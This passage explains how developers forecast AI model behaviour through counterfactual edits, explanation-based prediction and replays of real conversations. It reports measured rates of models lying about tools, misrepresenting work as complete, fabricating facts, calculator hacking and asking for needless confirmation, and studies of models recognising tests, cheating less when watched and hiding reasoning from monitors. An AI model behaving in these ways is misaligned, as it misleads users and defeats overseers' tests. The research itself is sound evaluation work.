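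These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. Each ReLU either passes its input on or replaces it with zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs, because their method could ignore many of them. Newer tools can be very fast. In one run of fifteen questions about an object-detection network listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), at least one tool settled thirteen, eleven of them in under three seconds.

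Worst-case hardness also doesn't favour running a model over explaining it. One run can confirm that a suspected bad input is bad, but no practical number of runs can show that no bad input exists. The proofs don't count against forecasting a single output or a rate, which are easier tasks than ruling out every exception. For language models, the more serious obstacle is often that nobody can state the property precisely, because a requirement such as "never gives dangerous medical advice" isn't a limit on a few numbers.

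### Inputs nobody has yet

The main objection to relying on runs is that they cover only the inputs one already has. The company can run its network on "My card was charged twice" to see how it sorts that message, but it can't do the same for next month's messages, which a correct explanation would also cover. Sometimes the forecaster has no access to the model. Karvonen and colleagues add that no clean experiment can answer some questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without mentioning it.

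A defender of running the model can reply that the company should choose inputs like the ones it expects. It can replay past conversations, or alter messages in a controlled way and see which changes affect where the network sends them. If the network still sends messages to billing after the company removes the sums of money from them, it will probably do the same with messages from a web form that strips out numbers.

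The runs alone don't show that a pattern found in some messages will hold in others, so anyone who forecasts the model's behaviour on unseen inputs needs some kind of explanation. That explanation can be a claim about behaviour, such as "sums of money make no difference", which requires no knowledge of features or weights.

### Changing one thing and comparing rates

A counterfactual input is a copy of an input with one thing changed. Karvonen and colleagues show how to use such inputs in one investigation of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user had asked the model to explain a script with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than `max`, then adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

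The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error because they suggest the limits of a range. It renamed them "a" and "b", left the rest of the script alone and ran the model another 30 times. The error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. A forecaster could predict errors with other functions whose names are misleading, though that prediction would need its own test.

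The system set one yes-or-no question before trying any edits and used it to judge every response. An investigator who can redefine an error after seeing the results can make almost any edit look important.

Most effects are smaller than this one, and then sampling error matters. Suppose the company also has a chat model that drafts replies, and wants to know whether the model offers a refund more often when a customer names a sum. It takes one message, makes a copy without the sum and runs each version 200 times. The model offers a refund in 62 replies to the first version and 38 replies to the second, or 31 and 19 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is approximately

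$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = 0.12 \pm 0.084$$

The difference is 12 points, with an interval from about 4 to 20. Naming the sum almost certainly affects the replies to this message, but the company can't tell whether the effect is small or large. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs.

Those 400 runs all concern one message. To learn about messages in general, the company should spread its runs over many of them. This is necessary with the sorting network, which always gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a run adds nothing. The company could take 200 different messages and run each one with and without a sum. Suppose 30 messages go to billing only with the sum and 6 only without it. The difference is again 12 points, but the interval is now about 6 to 18. Comparing two versions of the same message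 removes much of the variation between messages.

With 30 runs of each version and rates near one half, the margin of error would be about 25 points either way. Karvonen and colleagues allowed for this when they turned their experiments into test questions. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate changed by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged only if the rate changed by 15 points or less. They discarded edits that fell in between.

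### When no run shows the behaviour

Suppose the chat model never reveals another customer's address in 300 runs. The true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit close to

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean runs support the claim that the rate is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But if the model answers 100,000 messages a month, a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly 1,000 leaks. Showing by the same method that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean runs, so researchers look for estimates that need fewer samples.

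The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Three hundred runs on polite questions about opening hours provide very little evidence about how the model will respond when someone tries to trick it into giving out an address.

### Edits that mislead

An edit can change more than intended. Suppose the company deletes the sum from "You charged my card £30 twice". This also shortens the message and removes its digits. If the network's decision changes, any of these differences could be the cause. A third version, "You charged my card on 30 May twice", keeps the digits but not the sum. If it gets the same decision as the original, the digits probably matter more than the sum.

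Karvonen and colleagues had a language model compare each edited prompt with the original, without knowing the result, and flag edits that changed several things. It rejected about a tenth of the edits. In another check, an agent had to redo each edit from only a description, such as "change the athlete to a musician". About a tenth of the effects did not reproduce, which suggests that the exact wording had produced them.

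Edits can also create inputs that would never occur. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied an earlier editing method to the records of breast cancer patients and got combinations that made no medical sense. A model's response to an impossible patient may not predict its response to real ones. The researchers avoided this problem by using pairs of real records that differ in at most two details, such as age and cholesterol.

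Mayne and colleagues also criticise edits that change only one thing, because a model's decision may depend on a combination. An investigator looking for a cause still needs to isolate each factor, but someone testing a finished explanation should also change factors together. If the company cares about both sums of money and angry language, it can write four versions of each message, with both, with each alone, and with neither. This would show, for example, whether naming a sum matters only when the customer is polite.

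### Using features to choose variants

A forecaster can alter a message in endless ways, and running the model doesn't show which to try first. Features may help with that choice. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues, like Nanda, that SAEs are better at suggesting unknown concepts than at handling known ones. It cites tests on 113 classification tasks, in which SAE features added no predictive power to the original activations, and a more successful project that used features to find which themes in news headlines predict how many readers engage.

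The company could collect messages that its network sorted unexpectedly and look for features that fire more often on them than on ordinary messages. Suppose the description of one such feature is "signatures added by mobile phones". The company can add such a signature to some messages, remove it from others, and compare how often the network sorts messages unexpectedly with and without it. These runs test the signature directly, so if the description is wrong, the company has only wasted some runs.

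However, prompting a language model may produce the same ideas without access to the network's activations. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which a tool that translates activations into text had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the published cause was among the first three explanations at least 60 per cent of the time. There were only four cases, and the tool was not an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that such tools can help people scan many conversations for anything odd. The company could draw up one list of edits from features and another by prompting a language model, then compare how many edits on each list change the rates.

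### Scoring an explanation by its forecasts

Runs can also test explanations. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees the model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to an altered version, once without the explanation and once with it. Running the model on the altered question gives the answer to check the guesses against. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets the predictor guess such answers.

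The improvement depends on how much room there was to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the share of wrong guesses without the explanation:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictor's accuracy. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50 per cent without the explanations to 82.05 per cent with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, or 34.7 per cent. A negative gain means that predictors were less accurate with the explanations than without them.

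A gain of 100 per cent may be impossible. If the model's answers vary between runs, even a predictor who knows its most likely answer to every question will sometimes be wrong. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this variation limits the gain to 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 35.6 per cent.

### Explanations in words

Most recent tests of this kind evaluate a model's own explanations in ordinary language rather than descriptions of its features. Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of those discussed here. They asked 18 models to make binary decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five models, four of them from the 18, then tried to predict the original models' decisions on 7,000 altered cases. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with normalised gains between 11 and 37 per cent.

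The gain varied widely across the seven subjects, from 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes. Some models' explanations of their moral choices made the predictions worse. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave a preference for not taking active measures as its reason. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

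An explanation can help even when it comes from a different model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one generated by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer, the average gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any sensible argument for the answer, and little from information that only the model itself could provide.

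Explanations may help people predict a model's behavior much less than they help other models do so. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. When models made the predictions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. For 28 human volunteers, accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People who become much more confident but hardly more accurate may be worse off, though Hong and Roth present the result as a benefit to users.

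The results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. The volunteers gained 6 points when the new question included extra facts and lost 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written it.

A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared a model's own reasoning with input attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the answer. Attributions come from altering the input and measuring the effect, so they are neither the model's own account nor features of its activations. Three small models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to 1,204 follow-up questions about the same passages. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

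| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

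Adding a token to the most influential sentence makes the explanation less useful, which is odd because the predictor then has more information. The scores must partly reflect how GPT-5 mini reacts to different wording. Step-by-step reasoning was also far better here than a justification given after the answer, while the earlier study found almost no difference. Much of the reasoning's benefit had little to do with the particular model being predicted. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. It probably helped mainly by drawing the predictor's attention to facts in the passage.

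Karvonen and colleagues got less encouraging results when they studied surprising behaviour in real conversations. They trained two models to explain such behaviour, using the explanations from their investigations as examples. These models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific but false claims about what would change the behaviour.

### Features as aids to prediction

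Karvonen and colleagues also tested features directly. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with Gemma-3-27B, described a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. In some trials, Opus could also inspect Gemma's activations up to five times. With the SAE, each inspection covered up to 32 tokens and returned the 15 most active features on each token, with descriptions. The team also tested an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in free text.

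The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 proposed edits, for Opus and two other predictors. A score of 0.5 is random guessing.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

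None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini's. More inspections and more tokens did not help Opus. The tools also did not help in tests on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

The tools often changed the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better. But they listed concepts without connecting them, and a predictor needs to know that one thing in the prompt causes another thing in the output. For the natural-language autoencoder, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of such a link for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

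In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch usually set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor that saw only the conversation identified this source and predicted correctly. The predictor that was also given the autoencoder's descriptions, which referred to famous streamers, inferred that Gemma had come up with the name itself.

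The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies of models that researchers had trained to have a hidden habit. Such training tends to leave traces in the activations that stand out because they are unrelated to the current prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause of the model's behavior is usually in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

This is good evidence that a list of active features adds little to a careful reading of the conversation, but it doesn't show that the model's internals are useless for forecasting. The predictors couldn't remove features or trace how one feature affects another, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who could run the model wouldn't need the prediction, but they regard the test as a stand-in for harder questions that running the model can't answer.

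### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A predictor can also score well by ignoring the explanation and solving the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined this with text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession. A language model saw explanations along with some of a classifier's decisions, then predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts. The explanations included SAE features, input attributions and written rationales.

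Poché and colleagues chose the new texts so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50 per cent. But predictors given only the task and the category names scored over 70 per cent on several collections, so they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier itself. Presumably some texts lead both models to the same wrong category.

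Explanations usually raised the scores only slightly, and their content seemed to make little difference. One method's explanation of the category "dentist" was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", while an SAE's was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Predictors averaged 71.2 per cent with either method's explanations on the set of professions that included dentists.

One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the predictor can't rely on what it knows about dentists. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote an explanation that revealed only which category each label stood for, and it beat the explanations from every real method.

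These shortcuts may be part of why studies disagree. A strong predictor guesses well from the question alone, so an explanation can add less. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the predictor that started with the lowest accuracy gained 11.9 points from explanations, and the one that started with the highest gained 4.8. Explanations may also help more when a model makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, as with the patients, than when each behaviour has its own cause, as in the conversations Karvonen and colleagues collected. No study has yet varied these conditions separately.

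When the company tests an explanation of its sorting network, it can guard against both shortcuts by including many messages that the network sorts differently from how a sensible reader would, since a predictor can't get those right by solving the task. It can also test an empty explanation that only names the two teams. Because the test contains far more messages that the network sorts oddly than the company normally receives, the predictor's score won't show how accurate its forecasts would be on ordinary messages.

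## Replaying real conversations to forecast how often a behaviour will occur

To forecast how often a model will misbehave, a developer needs test inputs in the same proportions as the inputs users will send. Prompts written to provoke failures don't have those proportions, because their writers chose how many would be difficult. Suppose a company plans to replace the chat model that drafts its replies. It has months of real conversations with the old model, so it can have the new model reply in those conversations and count how often the new model misbehaves.

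OpenAI has started to do this before releasing models and calls it deployment simulation. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an overview, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurate the forecasts were.

### From old conversations to a predicted rate

The procedure has five steps:

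1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a test for each kind, which in OpenAI's case is a prompt for a grading model, and record the share of replies in which the grader finds the behaviour. This share is the forecast.
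5. After the release, apply the same tests to the new model's real conversations and publish the difference.

If the company replays 200,000 openings and the new model promises an undeserved refund in 60 of its replies, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X \to Y)$ for the rate of behaviour $c$ when model $X$ answers openings from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r_c(X)$ for the rate after $X$ is released. The method relies on the assumption that

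$$r_c(X \to Y) \approx r_c(X)$$

The assumption fails if people write different things to the new model, or if the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions the model works under after release.

### Tests on four releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason in writing before they answer. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and every conversation with an attached file, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

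The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 graded only the last reply in each conversation.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

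### Predicting the direction of a change

Developers often want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with a test OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content and three changes of model, 27 cases in all. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these (92 per cent), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 per cent).

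Part of this gap comes from the extremism category, where none of the models gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts. Those prompts therefore indicated no direction, which accounts for three of their six failures. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. Always guessing "more common" would have been right in 8 of the 13 cases, one more than the difficult prompts, so they were easy to beat. The replays were right 84 per cent of the time across all 20 behaviours, again counting only changes of at least 1.5 times, which is better evidence for them.

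### Predicting the rate

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the realised rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues measure such errors by dividing the larger rate by the smaller:

$$\text{multiplicative error} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right) = \frac{35.2}{1.7} \approx 21$$

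A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast 21 times too high would have the same error as this one. Subtracting the rates instead would make the forecast for fabricated facts look worse than the one for calculator hacking, because it was off by 195 cases per 100,000 rather than about 34, even though it was only 2.5 times too low. The team adds half a case to every count and one reply to every total so that the ratio stays finite when a behaviour never occurs.

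The error is too large to be due to chance. At the actual rate, 200,000 replays would have contained about 70 cases of calculator hacking, but the forecast corresponds to about three.

Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 behaviour-release pairs, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

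That correlation is less impressive when compared with a forecast that nothing will change. Some behaviours are common in every model and others are always rare, so an earlier model's rates also predict a later model's well. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both methods, but the worst error is 21 for the replays and about 5 for repeating the earlier rates.

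| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Realised | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
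| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The preregistered test also found no overall gain over assuming that rates would stay the same (p = 0.66). It scored each forecast by the probability the forecast gave to the observed number of cases. This scoring gives common behaviours more weight, and the loss on fabricated facts alone cancelled the gain on lying about tools.

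The replays did better than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. But this comparison includes only cases where the no-change forecast was wrong, and nobody knows before a release which cases those will be. Still, a developer who always assumes no change will never get a warning. The replays correctly indicated that lying about tools would triple, but they also indicated that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when in fact it tripled.

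The replays gave better rate estimates than the difficult prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content. The strength of the evidence that this wasn't luck depends on the version of the forecasts, with a p-value of 0.13 for those made before the release and 0.006 for the April ones. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, which raised the April p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues therefore don't count this result as a confirmation.

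The search for new misbehaviour also partly succeeded. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The team knows of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases, so this was the only test case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Separating two sources of error

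After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues could measure how much of the error came from the old openings and how much from the replay environment by also replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations. In the notation above,

$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right compares old openings with new ones while everything else stays the same. The second compares a replay with the real service, using the same model and source of openings, so it measures the error from the environment. The two errors can cancel. If old openings double the apparent rate and the replay environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

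The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and has since fixed it. If so, later forecasts should be considerably better, but the team's published chat results don't include a new release that would test this.

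A developer can look for environment errors before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations, since its real rates are already known. Replays of GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in real use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low, at 36.5 compared with a real rate of 63.4. Multiplying that forecast by the ratio of GPT-5.2's real rate to its replayed rate would have given about 54 and cut the error from a factor of 1.7 to 1.2. The same correction would have made the forecast for help with non-violent crime worse. But a developer who found a large gap for the old model would still have reason not to trust the forecast for that behaviour.

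Openings also go out of date. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. OpenAI sometimes changed ChatGPT's standing instructions partway through a release, which may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled openings from the whole period of each release, and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

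### Replaying agents with simulated tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chat model because its next step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other services. The files and services will have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

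Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and replaced the agent's model with the unreleased GPT-5.5. The simulator could draw on four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands
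- a database of real tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

In a test of realism, a GPT-5.4 model received a real continuation and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of the aids, and 49.5 per cent with all four. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

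That is a good result, but it shows only that one model failed to spot a difference, and a stronger model might succeed. In a test more directly relevant to forecasting, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and got rates of misbehaviour that were, according to OpenAI, "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. This is easier than replaying a new model, which may go about the task differently, because a model replayed on its own sessions tends to issue similar commands and the original session has most of the answers. In the replays, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

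### Replays from public conversations

Few people outside an AI company can see its users' conversations. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took conversation openings from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had used older ChatGPT models for free and agreed to the release of their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models, then compared the results with OpenAI's private data.

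The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the prediction from WildChat is 10 cases per 100,000, the real figure could easily be 1 or 100. This accuracy is enough to separate common failures from very rare ones. For the three releases that Williams and colleagues studied, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50.

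Replaying WildChat conversations with a new model can reveal its unusual behaviours, even though the original conversations don't contain them. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in these replays at about the same rate as in real use.

Predictions were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting work as complete. They report raw errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all kinds of misalignment, since a multiplicative error is never below 1. The figure of 37 may come from ratios calculated without the added half case, and such ratios can become enormous when a behaviour is very rare. A separate score that allows for rare events also showed significantly larger errors for the six, so the difference is probably real, but its size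 is unclear.

The likely reason is that WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to roughly forecast how a chatbot will handle hateful requests, but would need different data for a coding agent.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can't judge without seeing that the model has doubts.

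### When a model recognises a test

Every method that runs the model relies on the model behaving the same way after release as it did in testing. The main threat to this assumption is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass the test and then misbehave in use, and more test runs will not reveal the problem.

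Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replays | Traditional tests |
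|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Model writes that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6 times the rate in real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6 times the rate in real use | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests were easy to recognise because they included exam questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". The model's reasoning shows that it relied heavily on such clues. Many of the false alarms in real use came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

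These figures are the best argument for replays. A model can treat tests and real use differently only if it can distinguish them, and GPT-5.2 apparently couldn't distinguish a replay from an ordinary conversation. More capable models may detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed. For example, the earlier replies in a replayed conversation come from a different model, and a new model might detect that they differ from what it would have written.

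Recent models do consider more often whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness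 to nearly the level of American ones within months.

A model may consider whether it is in a test without acting on the thought, so a forecaster also needs to know how much its behaviour changes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for not answering this question about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used interpretability tools to look inside the model for signs of test awareness, including awareness it didn't put into words. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, these signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But the figure doesn't show whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

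Evaluation awareness can make a forecast too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent runs into something like a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

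A smaller experiment found the more familiar effect, that a model cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it did so in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced this to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice describes the work, which took a few days and covered a single task, as very tentative. The result may also be compatible with the findings of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line both announced a test and hinted at what it measured.

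A company can run the same kind of check on its own model by adding and removing a line about testing in the input. If the rate of misbehaviour changes, forecasts from recognisable tests need a wide margin of error, and replays that look like real use become more important.

Replays have a weakness because several of the graders depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the statement was untrue. If a new model stops writing this down, the measured rate will fall even if the model misleads users as often as before. The forecast will still appear accurate when checked after the release, because the same grader will miss the same kinds of cases in the real conversations.

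### New uses, long interactions and very rare events

Old conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had. If the company lets its new model issue refunds, some customers will try to trick it into paying them, and the archive contains no such attempts because there was nothing to gain. The four GPT-5 releases were fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do.

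The method also tests one reply at a time. In a real conversation, the new model's reply affects what the user writes next, so a small difference between models can grow over many exchanges. If the new model flatters people slightly more than the old one, some of them may confide in it more, which gives it more occasions to flatter them. A replay can't capture this because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Their forecast for emotional reliance was three times too low. Such effects could explain the error, but a single category is weak evidence and there are other possible causes.

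Replaying conversations reveals only behaviours common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. By the 3/n rule, a million replays without a failure would still be compatible with a rate 30 times as high. Developers can oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, or try to estimate the rate without observing a failure.

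## Behaviours too rare to sample, and estimates made from the weights

Suppose the company wants to know whether its chat model reveals another customer's address more often than once in a billion replies. By the 3/n rule, it would need three billion runs without a leak. If the rate is one in a billion, measuring it to within about 20 per cent would take 100 billion runs, because the company would have to see roughly 100 leaks. At a hundredth of a cent per run, those 100 billion runs would cost $10 million.

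Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At that volume, even a failure this rare could happen every day in a widely used model. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that an input that almost never occurs in testing can become common after release, especially if people are looking for ways to make the model misbehave.

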